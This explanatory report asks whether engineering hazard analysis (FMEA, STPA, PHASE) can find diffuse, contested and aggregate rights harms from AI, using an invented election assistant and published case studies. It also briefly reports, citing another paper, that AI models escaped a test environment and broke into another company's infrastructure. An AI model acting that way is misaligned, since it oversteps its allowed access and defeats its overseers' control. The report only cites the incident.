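# Can hazard analysis methods capture diffuse rights harms from AI systems?

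## What are diffuse, contested and aggregate rights harms?

Hazard analysis is a family of engineering procedures for working out how a system could cause a loss and what would prevent it. Human rights due diligence is a company's ongoing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting its harms to people's rights. People who assess AI systems borrow from both, though neither was designed for AI. These methods suit some AI harms well enough, namely those where a person is plainly injured and someone can trace the injury back to a fault. Other harms are diffuse, meaning spread so thinly that nobody complains; contested, meaning that informed people disagree about whether they are harms at all; or aggregate, meaning that they become visible only when someone adds up thousands of cases.

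Imagine an AI assistant that answers the public's questions about elections. It is an invention, but an ordinary one, and it could do damage in at least these ways:

- Harm A: it gives a voter the wrong registration deadline. The voter misses the real one and loses the vote.
- Harm B: it describes the parties with a slight slant, in every answer and always in the same direction.
- Harm C: it makes more mistakes in minority languages than in the majority language, which shows only when someone compares the groups.

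### Harm, hazard, risk and rights

Diffuse, contested and aggregate rights harms don't count as harms under a definition that is standard in product safety. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for people who write safety standards, limits harm to injury or damage to people's health and damage to property or the environment. *Harm*, a lexicon entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), gives this 2014 wording alongside the 1999 wording, which required the injury to be physical. Neither version covers the loss of a vote. Researchers who study AI tend to define harm more broadly. To cover rights, a definition has to be about as broad as the one in *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms by severity, which includes psychological and "otherwise consequential" damage to individuals, groups or society.

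The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm". Engineers who study whole systems use the word a little differently. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. The election assistant is in such a state if it still has last year's registration deadline. The outdated deadline does no damage in a quiet month, but it produces harm A in the final week of registration if a voter checks nowhere else.

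Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines *risk* (2013) as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words but applies them to "health, safety or fundamental rights". In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that this fit is awkward, because the definition seems to call for numbers and a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace to count. They also observe that EU lawmakers and the European Commission have never set out a specific method for the calculation.

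A human right is an entitlement that people have because they are human and that states have promised in treaties to protect, such as the right to vote or freedom from discrimination. EU law usually uses the term "fundamental right", especially for the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include human dignity, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the right to an effective remedy. A rights-holder is anyone whose rights a system may affect, whether or not that person uses it. For example, a candidate whose party always comes off slightly worse in the assistant's answers is a rights-holder, even if the candidate has never used the assistant.

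### Thin, disputed and visible only in the total

A diffuse harm is spread over so many people that each person's share is small or goes unnoticed. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where a single post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects of many posts accumulate. They add that the size of the risk depends on what the assessor chooses to count. Any one interaction may be very unlikely to cause harm, while it may be almost certain that at least one interaction will cause harm during the year. Both estimates are correct, so a company that wants a low one can choose to assess a single interaction.

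A diffuse harm is different from a rare one. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong deadline in one of every 100,000 conversations, and holds five million conversations before polling day. About fifty people get the wrong date. Those who act on it each lose their vote, and the rest of the public loses nothing directly. Harm B is diffuse because everyone who asks about a party gets a slightly slanted answer, perhaps too slightly for anyone to notice.

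A contested harm is an effect that informed people disagree about whether to call a harm, often because two rights conflict. Better data will not always settle the disagreement. Even if a company measured exactly how often its assistant mentions each party's scandals, people could still disagree about whether equal mention is fair when one party has had more scandals. Critics would appeal to voters' right to form an opinion freely, and defenders would appeal to freedom of expression and the public's right to know.

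The vocabulary for these harms is unsettled. The lawyer Ravi Naik told the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that "bias" probably means very different things to human rights lawyers, data scientists and statisticians (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). The barrister Louise Hooper told the same committee in a December session that developers can code for fairness to individuals or fairness between groups "but very rarely for both", and she called many such decisions political (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) finds no clear consensus on a full list of the harms AI can do, and treats thresholds as a way to separate morally trivial differences from substantial harms. Someone has to choose the threshold, and for harm B most of the dispute may be about that choice.

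An aggregate harm appears only when someone adds up many cases or compares groups. Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, told the Joint Committee at that December session that automated decisions may look broadly free of bias one at a time and still form collective patterns that "we are not able to spot". In Harm C, for example, suppose the assistant gets 2 per cent of its answers wrong in the majority language and 6 per cent wrong in a minority one. A person who receives a wrong answer in the minority language cannot tell whether it is one of the mistakes everybody risks or one of the extra ones. The discrimination is visible only when someone compares the two error rates.

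Police use of facial recognition is a real example. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer with the law reform charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that British police had used certain face-matching algorithms for over a year before the Home Office released evidence about their accuracy. She said the algorithms were 100 times more inaccurate for black women than for white women. The police have no duty to tell an arrested person that they used the tool in the case, so a woman it wrongly matched could not have discovered the pattern from her own experience or known to look for it.

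Record-keeping can also hide patterns of this kind. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, assigns each incident only to the first layer at which harm occurred. It classes a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned under the system's own capability, and a harm that exists only in aggregate under "systemic", together with effects on labour markets, institutions and the information ecosystem. These rules are reasonable for counting incidents, but they don't suit harm C well. Reported one by one, its wrong answers would all count as capability failures. The inequality between the languages would enter the data only if somebody had already compared them and reported the inequality as a separate incident.

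One harm can be diffuse, contested and aggregate at once, as harm B is. Each answer influences a reader very little, people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like, and no single answer proves a consistent lean. The harm alleged in litigation over the company Workday's hiring software also has all three features. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems and how institutions respond, describes the allegedly discriminatory outcomes as spread across thousands of applicants and many employers. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, an employer sees only its own applicants, and the parties dispute whether the total amounts to discrimination. Harm A has none of these features. It has a victim, a plain loss and a wrong date on a screen. This makes it a useful check on the methods, because a method that misses harm A is unlikely to do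 better with the others.

### Where the two traditions come from

Hazard analysis grew out of actual and feared accidents in weapons, aircraft and industrial plants. In 1949, the US military wrote down an early form of Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which lists how each part or step can fail and scores each failure. *STPA Primer* dates most traditional techniques to more than fifty years ago, when designers worried mainly about parts breaking. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is newer, and looks for unsafe control actions in a model of who controls what, with what feedback. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. Two features make STPA a candidate for AI. First, Thomas lists flawed requirements, software errors and human errors among the things it can capture, so an analyst can begin without a broken part. Second, its definition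 of loss is far broader than Guide 51's definition of harm. Under the handbook's definition, which Eclipse reproduces in its software documentation, a loss involves "something of value to stakeholders". Losing a vote can therefore count as a loss, as can losing a fair hearing for a small party, provided that someone taking part in the analysis proposes it.

Human rights due diligence arose in response to abuses in garment factories, mines and oil fields, which campaigners documented from the 1990s. These abuses often took place in countries whose governments could not or would not stop them, and human rights treaties bound only states. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie developed. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them,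 and victims should have access to a remedy. A company is supposed to use due diligence to find out whether it is meeting its responsibility. An assessor starts with the people an activity may affect, asks which of their rights are at stake, and considers how the machinery works only later, if at all. The Principles are not binding law, though some governments have since written parts of them into statute.

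### Why the choice of method matters now

The method an organisation uses affects which harms it can name. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make this argument about AI risk in general. They write that risk is discussed as an objective property of models, when it results from "human choices about what to name, measure, and address", and that these choices shape which harms get priority. They give two examples from summer 2026. After the US government raised the possibility that users could unlock offensive cyber capabilities in Anthropic's newly released models, discussion centred on capabilities and risk thresholds. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, news coverage focused on rogue agents, and the independent investigation excluded governance.

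Two hand-picked incidents cannot show how much attention the vocabulary diverts, and the break-in at another company probably deserved most of the attention it received. The argument also applies to the language of rights, which reflects someone's choice about what to name. But the narrower point seems right: a company with no category for a slight but constant bias will not measure it, and so cannot rank it.

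It is also hard to trace a rights harm to its cause. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights describes AI systems as opaque, so that it is unclear why they produce a given result, and finds that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. Lefley had told the committee that nobody can seek redress for an AI-related harm without knowing that AI was involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes responsibility as distributed across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, with harms that are hard to trace to specific design choices.

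Even harm A is harder to trace in these conditions. The fault might lie with the model's training data, an outdated web page the assistant retrieved, or a product team that left out a warning to check the official site. The voter, turned away weeks later, may not connect the refusal with the conversation. With harms B and C, there may be no refusal to make anyone look for a cause.

Complaints are therefore an unreliable way to detect these harms. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that diffuse or cumulative harms appear harder to contest. It also describes a partial exception, in which public interest groups coordinated several similar lawsuits over harm to teenagers who used the chatbot service Character.AI. The collective framing drew attention to recurring risks and contributed to changes in the service. But those groups started from cases in which a family already knew that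 something had gone wrong. Finding harms that nobody feels individually requires a deliberate search and a method for conducting it.

Governments may soon have to say which. According to its summary in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee wants legislation that would require due diligence from everyone in the AI supply chain, with demands that vary by the actor's role and the gravity of the risk. On 1 December, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the government's reply, due in mid-November, had still not appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which approaches a similar problem through safety and security, puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in the UK's approach. A legal duty to look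 for harm will achieve little if the usual methods miss harms B and C.

To capture a harm like these, a method must find it, rank it sensibly and lead to a change. Finding harm C means comparing languages before anybody complains. Ranking harm B sensibly means not putting it last just because each reader's share is small, but also not placing every slight slant above a lost vote. The change might be to the model, the product around it or the decision to release it, and it should be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company made it.

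## How does engineering hazard analysis find harms?

An engineer using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and works out what damage would follow if each one failed. An engineer using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them. With either method, the engineer would quickly find harm A, the wrong registration deadline. The starting point makes a large difference in finding harm B, the slight slant, and harm C, the extra mistakes in minority languages.

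### FMEA takes one failure at a time

In the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, guidance on assessing military equipment, the analyst asks six questions about each component: how it can fail, what might cause the failure, what the effects would be, how serious they would be, how anyone would detect the failure, and what safeguards exist. The answers go into a table with a row for each failure. One sample row covers a blocked seawater intake in a ship's ballast system. The blockage stops the ballast tanks from filling, which makes the ship less stable. The crew can spot the problem from the valve indicators and tank gauges, then clear the intake with steam or rely on the three other intakes.

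A language model has no intake to block, but it does have functions that it can perform badly. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to the development of image generators, using these steps:

1. List the functions of the system or the steps of the process.
2. For each one, list the failure modes, meaning the ways it could go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
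4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could detect the failure, and score detection from 1 (most likely to detect it) to 10 (least likely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN), and use it to decide which failures to act on first.

A higher detection score means a failure is harder to detect. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA* gives a failure a 10 if the controls cannot detect it or if no control exists, which raises the failure's priority. According to the trade journal Quality Magazine, the newer FMEA handbook replaces the multiplication of scores with a matrix of action priorities, though teams still rate severity, occurrence, and detection.

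Here is how a team might fill in the row for harm A. The scores are invented.

| Column | Entry for harm A |
|---|---|
| Function | Tell voters the registration deadline |
| Failure mode | Gives last year's deadline |
| Effect | The voter misses the real deadline and cannot vote |
| Cause | The assistant retrieved an outdated web page |
| Current control | Staff check a sample of answers once a month |
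| Severity | 8 |
| Occurrence | 2 |
| Detection | 7 |
| RPN | 112 |

This is a good row because it identifies a cause that somebody can remove and shows that a monthly check is too slow for the last week of registration. The version of FMEA for AI in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would lead a team to the same cause, because it lists changes in retrieved documents among the problems that can pass straight into a system's outputs. It also covers failures in tools, human processes and governance, and includes the observable signals that would reveal each failure.

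The team can also add Harm C to the table if someone thinks of it. Rismani and colleagues sort failure modes into types, including complete loss of a function and partial performance of it, and point out that a function may work well for one group and poorly for another. The team could therefore write that the assistant answers less accurately in the minority language than in the majority one. If nobody compares accuracy in the two languages, the row gets a 10 for detection.

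Whether anyone writes that row depends on who is on the team. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, publishes an FMEA guide for nursing homes that calls for a team of people who carry out the process every day. The suggested members include nurses, housekeepers and physical therapists, but no residents. Such a team makes sense for finding out how medicines really get to the bedside. But a similar team for the election assistant, made up of engineers who all work in the majority language, might never think of dividing the function by language.

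### A slanted answer may not be a failure

Harm B is harder to list as a failure, because the assistant does perform the function "describe the parties' positions". Suppose the slant comes from press coverage in the training data. The retrieval system finds relevant pages, the model summarises them fluently, and no component does anything its designers would call a fault, so a team that lists failures has nothing to record.

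The team could rewrite the function as "describe the parties even-handedly", which would make the slant a failure. But the team would need a standard of even-handedness to say when the function had failed. People disagree about that standard, and none of the six steps helps to settle the disagreement.

Even if harm B gets a row, it may drop out at the scoring stage. CMS tells teams to rate the most likely outcome of a failure instead of the worst one, and expects them to find some failures inconsequential. It cautions against rating everything as serious, noting that some delays in treatment "may actually go unnoticed by the resident". This is reasonable advice for a nursing home with limited staff, but it removes harm B almost by definition, since the most likely outcome of one slightly slanted answer is that nothing happens. The slant would get a severity of 1, which limits its RPN to 100,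 below that of harm A, even if it appears in every answer and no control can detect it.

Practice varies, and the UK Ministry of Defence's ballast example includes a worst case in which the crew is slow to act. But the table still has no column for the number of people a failure reaches. Occurrence is a rate, which on the CMS scale runs from one failure in five attempts down to fewer than one in 500,000. The wrong deadline, given in one conversation in 100,000, would rank near the bottom of that scale even though it would misinform about fifty people.

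Other traditional techniques start similarly. According to a University of Idaho textbook, a team doing a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) combines guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" with a process parameter such as flow to find possible deviations from the designers' intentions. To estimate the probability of an event, engineers typically draw a fault tree, which uses "and" and "or" to link individual failures to the event they would produce. Neither technique is useful until someone recognises the slant as a deviation or a failure.

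### STPA starts with what people could lose

Leveson and Thomas's handbook on STPA describes a day when car ferries on the coast of Washington state came to a standstill because rental cars would not start. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as parked cars do on a moving ferry. The disabled cars blocked the decks until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices and the ferries were all working, so nobody could have prevented this by looking for a broken part.

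*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, and describes STPA as suited to hazards among components that are each working "as designed". The slant in harm B is a hazard of this kind if it comes from ordinary training on ordinary sources. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) say that an FMEA analyst divides a system up and looks for likely failures, while an STPA analyst looks at control and feedback and does not estimate likelihood.

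**Step 1: losses and hazards.** The people with a stake in the system say what they value, and the analyst turns each answer into a loss. For the election assistant, the list might be:

- L-1: An eligible voter loses the vote.
- L-2: Voters lose equal access to accurate information.
- L-3: A party loses a fair hearing.

The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses under worst-case conditions. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten, each describing a condition of the whole system that its designers can control. Two hazards matter most for the thin harms. The assistant's error rate may differ between languages, which leads to L-2, and its descriptions may consistently favour one party, which leads to L-3.

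Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, for example that the error rate in one language must not exceed the rate in another by more than a set amount. In the handbook's aircraft examples, such amounts are often "TBD" (to be determined), as in a rule that an aircraft must start to slow down within TBD seconds of landing. Engineers can calculate this number from the aircraft and the runway. They have no such calculation for how much slant is acceptable, so for harm B the limit may stay undefined, or the developer may set it alone.

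**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Each one acts on what it believes about the thing it controls, which the handbook calls its process model. A small version for the assistant could look like this, assuming that the election authority can demand corrections:

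| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election authority | Developer | Publishes official dates, demands corrections | The developer's replies |
| Developer | Model | Trains it, chooses its sources, releases updates | One overall accuracy figure, user complaints |
| Model | User | Answers questions | The user's next message |

Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not imply obedience, so the user can be placed at the bottom even though the user asks the questions and can ignore the answers. They also say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results much, because an analyst who confuses a command with feedback will still find the same problem at a later step.

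**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** According to the handbook, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and there are no others. All four can produce harm A:

- A controller fails to act. The model does not tell the user to check the date with the election authority.
- It acts when it should not. The model gives last year's deadline.
- It acts at the wrong time. The developer loads the new deadline after registration has closed.
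- It acts for too long or stops too soon. The developer removes a notice about an extended deadline while the extension is still running.

A complete entry has five parts, which make the analyst say who does what and when it is dangerous. For harms B and C, the entries might read:

| Part | Harm B | Harm C |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model | The developer |
| Type | provides | does not provide |
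| Control action | a description of the parties | a correction to minority-language answers |
| Context | when the wording favours the same party as its earlier answers did | when the error rate is higher in that language than in the majority one |
| Hazard | Descriptions lean consistently towards one party (L-3) | Error rates differ between languages (L-2) |

The entry for harm B relies on two details in the handbook. Leveson and Thomas let the context include a controller's previous actions, so the analyst can record a repeated slant that no single answer would reveal. They also tell analysts to consider whether an action might go in the wrong direction, as when an aircraft brakes harder on one side and turns when it should go straight. The assistant's slant is fairly similar, because the amount of praise or criticism in each answer may be acceptable even though the direction is always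 the same.

In the fourth and final step, the analyst writes **loss scenarios** that explain why each unsafe action might happen. The controller may break down, follow a bad decision rule, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or rely on wrong information about the situation. Scenarios also cover sound instructions that are not carried out properly, such as a corrected deadline that never reaches the live system.

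In harm C, the developer wrongly believes the assistant works for everyone. Suppose one question in twenty arrives in the minority language, and the error rate is 6 per cent for those questions and 2 per cent for the rest. The overall rate is 2.2 per cent, close to the majority's. The analyst then has to explain why the developer sees only the overall rate, which in this case is because nobody breaks the test results down by language.

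### A missing measurement is a finding

The strongest argument for using STPA on harms that nobody notices individually is that it lets an analyst report missing feedback as a finding. Leveson and Thomas list cases where the necessary feedback "does not exist" among the causes of unsafe control. They add that simply drawing the control structure can make some flaws "painfully obvious", such as a controller that must make decisions without the information it needs.

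So an analyst can record as a finding that nobody measures the assistant's error rates by language, without needing a victim, a complaint, or evidence that the minority-language answers are worse. The finding would be correct even if those answers turned out to be just as good, because the developer had no way of knowing that. It also leads directly to a change that an outsider can check, such as requiring the developer to report error rates for each language before every release.

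The table above shows other gaps. The election authority can demand corrections, but the only feedback it receives is the developer's replies. A voter who is turned away after relying on a wrong deadline could complain to the developer, but nothing prompts the voter to do so or to tell the authority where the date came from. No one receives a comparison of how the model describes different parties across thousands of answers, which is the measurement needed for harm B.

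But every system lacks many measurements, and most of them don't matter. In the handbook, the analyst decides which feedback is necessary by working down from the constraints to each controller's responsibilities, then to the information it needs to meet them, and finally to the feedback that provides that information. A brake controller responsible for preventing skids, for example, needs wheel speed data. The developer needs error rates by language only if somebody has made it responsible for equal accuracy. That responsibility comes from L-2, so without L-2 on the list, a single overall accuracy figure looks adequate.

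FMEA partly accounts for the same kind of gap with its detection score of 10, but the score applies only to failures the team has already thought of. An STPA analyst can find the gap first and leave someone else to measure how large the problem is.

### Where a diffuse harm can still drop out

A diffuse harm is more likely to be dropped at the scoring stage of an FMEA than in the middle of an STPA. Leveson and Thomas call STPA a worst-case method, and they do not let analysts drop a hazard just because its usual outcome is mild. For harm B, the analyst has to consider an undecided voter in a close race who reads nothing else. The same rule keeps very small slants on the list along with large ones, so it doesn't help analysts decide how much attention each deserves.

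The analysis is more likely to miss the harm when the losses are listed. The handbook allows any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but it also lets management, government regulations or customers define the losses. A candidate who has never used the assistant is none of these, and neither is a minority-language speaker who gave up on it after two bad answers. If the company considers L-3 and rejects it, following the handbook's advice to document explicit exclusions should leave a record that others can challenge. If nobody proposes L-3, the finished analysis will not show that it is missing.

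The control structure can also hide people. To keep diagrams manageable, Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping similar elements, such as treating two or three pilots as one flight crew. The table for the election assistant likewise has a single entry for "user". This doesn't matter for harm A, but it merges the two language groups that an analyst would have to compare to find harm C. The candidate does not appear in the table because they neither give the assistant instructions nor receive its answers. An analyst could split the users by language and add a channel for parties to report unfair descriptions, but would need a reason to do so, most likely a loss that already mentions those people.

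### PHASE adapts STPA for AI

Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) is a guideline for people with no training in system safety. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) developed it in *From Silos to Systems* by carrying out STPA on three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps and adds advice on what to look for at each.

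In the first step, analysts identify possible losses from published lists of AI harms, regulation in the relevant industry, and research with affected communities. PHASE sorts these into three kinds: safety-critical losses, such as death and injury; performance-related losses, such as wasted time and damage to a company's reputation; and sociotechnical losses, such as loss of privacy or diversity. Analysts also choose what each analysis covers, such as data collection, model development or everyday use, because different people have control at each stage.

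The second step is close to ordinary STPA, and its controllers include teams as well as software. For the third step, Rismani and colleagues describe three sources of unsafe control actions: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and breakdowns in communication. A communication breakdown occurs, for example, when a team receives its safety requirements too late to act on them before a launch. In the fourth step, analysts look for technical faults, users' mistaken ideas of how the system works, and missing feedback between teams. In the storyboard case, the diagram had no feedback loop between the data scientist and the analyst responsible for safety requirements, which suggested weak quality control of the training data.

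PHASE addresses the weakest point in STPA, the list of losses. An analyst of the election assistant who consulted a published list of AI harms would have a good chance of finding unequal quality of service and writing L-2. But these prompts do not make the list of losses complete. The losses for the sepsis model were death or injury, lost time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of privacy. Unequal accuracy between groups of babies was not listed separately, though an analyst could still reach it through death or injury. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' values and assumptions affect the result, and that the work takes time and expertise.

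They also present PHASE as a way to detect hazards that build up from many small issues. These are mostly issues in different parts of the system, where separate teams each consider their own problem minor. The assistant might have slightly thin training data in the minority language, a slightly outdated index of web pages, and a test set that nobody has reviewed for a year. Together these could produce a serious hazard, which PHASE is well suited to finding. A diffuse harm like harm B instead accumulates across people. A single cause pushes each of millions of readers very slightly, and adding up the faults in the system does not measure the total effect on them.

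Rismani and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is especially relevant to harm B. STPA represents every relationship as control and feedback, so social influence is hard to represent. An arrow from the model to the user can show that a slanted description reached the user, but not whether it changed the user's mind or whether the user repeated it to friends who never used the assistant.

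## What has hazard analysis found when applied to AI's social harms?

Researchers applying FMEA and STPA to AI systems have produced long lists of possible social harms, including a few that are diffuse or visible only in aggregate. The lists are plausible and sometimes surprising, but they are weaker evidence that the methods work, because the researchers usually did the analysis themselves and did not check afterward whether the harms became less common.

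### Six analyses of image generators

In the most detailed trial, a 2023 study of text-to-image models, Rismani and colleagues tested whether FMEA and STPA would reveal social and ethical risks without adaptation. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed eight people who had built, evaluated or managed the release of image generators. One researcher then applied both methods to three parts of developing and using an image generator: filtering the training data, combining the generator with filters that screen prompts and images, and using the finished tool to make a film storyboard. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, so together they took less than two working weeks, not counting the interviews and workshops.

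| Part of the work | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the generator with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The matching totals are a coincidence, and the counts are a poor guide to which method is better, because an analyst can record the same problem as one failure or several. Rismani and colleagues also narrowed their analyses to keep the work manageable. Their FMEA of storyboarding covered three of the film-maker's seven steps, and their STPA of data filtering covered four of the six control actions they had identified.

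Of the 22 failure modes in data filtering, 12 had clear social or ethical implications, such as sensitive personal data passing through a filter and reappearing in the generator's output. The other ten concerned image quality or how well pictures matched their captions.

The STPA list for the same work overlapped with the FMEA list but also included failures between teams, such as late delivery of the filtering requirements. Rismani and colleagues linked that delay to all three of their hazards: low-quality data, harmful data and data that lacked diversity. FMEA missed the delay because the analyst had listed the filters' functions, which do not include delivering requirements on time.

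The storyboard analyses found mostly ordinary frustrations, such as an artist being unable to write a prompt in their native language or getting a poor picture. But Rismani and colleagues point out that such failures become a social risk when only some groups experience them, as when the tool cannot draw concepts from an artist's culture. Harm C, the election assistant's extra mistakes in minority languages, follows the same pattern.

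### A filter that removes new words

One finding from the data analysis is a good example of a diffuse harm. According to the public documentation for Parti, a Google image generator, preparing the data included filtering out text that was not in English. The analyst considered that the filter might not work at all, catch too little, remove too much or do something unintended. The last possibility led to the suggestion that the filter could delete English words that are new or used only by certain social groups.

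This matters, Rismani and colleagues explain, because new words often come from historically marginalised groups. If a filter removes those words from the training data, the generator may be unable to draw what they describe, and artists from those groups may eventually stop using it.

Probably no one would have complained about this. An artist who types a recent slang word and gets an irrelevant picture loses a minute and tries another word. The engineers see a filter removing foreign text, as it should, and have no particular reason to read what it removed. Testing the finished model might not reveal the problem either, because the tester would have to think of the missing words first. The analyst could find it without a victim or access to the model, by going through a list of processing steps and asking the same questions about each one.

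The finding is still a hypothesis because Rismani and colleagues did not run a filter over real text and count the words it removed. Anyone with access to such a filter could do this fairly easily. The STPA produced the same finding, but the same person led both analyses, so this is not independent confirmation.

It is also unclear how much the methods themselves contributed to these results. Rismani and colleagues left the steps of FMEA and STPA unchanged, but all their analyses drew on material from workshops. In those workshops, one of the researchers presented a published classification of social harms and led a discussion of the harms that artists saw in image generators. Engineers without that preparation might have identified the ten quality problems but fewer of the other twelve.

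The example suggests that FMEA can find diffuse harms that occur when a component fails at its stated function. Here the component is the filter, and the harm follows when it fails on certain inputs. Harm B, the slight political slant, may involve no such failure.

### An image that might be harmful or might be art

One failure mode in the storyboard analysis was that the artist selects images that could harm a particular audience. Rismani and colleagues noted that this may not be a failure, depending on the artist's intent, because some political art is meant to provoke.

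They were right to record the disagreement, but FMEA gave them no way to resolve it. The control in that row is user testing and reporting, which would reveal that some people object to an image but not establish whether the artist should withdraw it. The row's effect column also lists dissatisfaction with the generated images, as do the rows above it about artists who cannot find a suitable picture, although the harm in this row would fall on the audience. This may be only a copying error, but it is an easy one to make when the function under analysis is "artist selects image", because that function directs attention to the artist rather than the audience.

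### Losses that belong to a whole society

An STPA of police facial recognition came closer to naming aggregate harms directly. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) divided the possible losses into those that individuals experience and those that "can only be described at the societal level". The societal losses included loss of opportunity for a population or demographic group, and loss of privacy through a surveillance state "or perception thereof". Including perception extends the analysis to people whom the police have never searched for but who behave differently because they think they might be watched.

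Others have also included social values in the list of losses. *E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA to check AI products against ethical requirements, gives loss of fairness as an example alongside loss of assets and reputation. However, the analyst still has to define what counts as unfair.

Besides the losses, Jatho and colleagues listed 32 unsafe control actions and 21 hazards, one of which was a difference in performance between demographic groups. They treated the development team as a controller whose control actions included defining social and ethical measures of success. If the team does not define these measures, it may never examine small differences in accuracy between groups. The analysis therefore links a harm that nobody can see in a single arrest to a decision that the team can change.

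They also showed that a system with a high accuracy rate can still make many errors. If the police ran a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, it would misidentify about 5,400 of them. A company's promise of accuracy above 99 per cent for every demographic group would still allow large disparities between groups. A system that is 99.9 per cent accurate for one group and 99.1 per cent accurate for another meets that standard but makes nine times as many errors per search in the second group.

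That arithmetic is simple, but none of STPA's four steps requires it. Jatho and colleagues seem to have noticed this gap, since they concluded from their other case study that the frequency of hazardous states matters for any system used on a large scale.

### Prescription scores

The other case study was of US states' prescription drug monitoring programmes. Many of these programmes give doctors and pharmacists a score meant to indicate each patient's risk of drug misuse. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* introduced this application of STPA in 2022. For the 2023 version, Jatho and colleagues assembled five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert. They condensed more than thirty losses into five categories, including unequal benefit or harm between groups.

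Their main finding was a mismatch between the programmes' purpose and what the score measures. The states wanted to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. The developers optimised the score to reduce drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. STPA helped the team describe how success at the second aim could undermine the first:

1. The programme adds up the scores of all of a doctor's patients.
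2. A doctor who worries about that total becomes reluctant to treat a patient with a high score.
3. The patient, still in pain, looks for drugs elsewhere.
4. The illegal supply is more dangerous, so the patient is more likely to die of an overdose.

The harm is unusual in that it starts with an aggregate figure and affects an individual. A patient may lose treatment because of a total made up mostly of other people's scores.

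Jatho and colleagues say that they found the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, whereas earlier researchers needed substantial effort to identify it. The comparison is unfair because the team had no access to a real scoring system and relied partly on published research that recreated and tested similar models. People who have read about a problem will usually find it faster than those who discovered it. The team also pointed out that overdose deaths rose nationally while opioid prescribing fell. This fits the explanation but is weak support for it, since illegally made fentanyl spread during the same period.

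The error rates also came from the earlier research. Kilby, whose work the team cites, found that only 11 per cent of patients with the top 1 per cent of scores were true positives, so the scores were wrong about roughly eight of every nine patients in that group. STPA gave the team a reason to list "excessive false positives" as a hazard and to connect it with patients losing care, but measuring the error rate required data and a working model. For rights harms, it seems sensible to divide the work this way, using hazard analysis to decide what to measure and why, and leaving the measurement to others.

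### Would a second team find the same harms?

Jatho and colleagues describe STPA as a repeatable process, but they do not report having a second team analyze either system. Four people worked on both case studies, so the two analyses do not come from independent groups. They acknowledge that the results depend on which experts take part, "much more so than a conventional safety analysis effort". They also write that the sociologist's involvement benefited both studies, although the sociologist was only on the first team. If one person's influence can carry over to a second study, a company that invites only engineers may get noticeably different results.

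The sensible test is to have several teams analyze the same system description separately and count how many hazards they find in common. A low count would be especially worrying for diffuse harms. A user will probably discover an obvious danger that a team overlooks, such as a wrong registration deadline, but a slight slant may go unnoticed.

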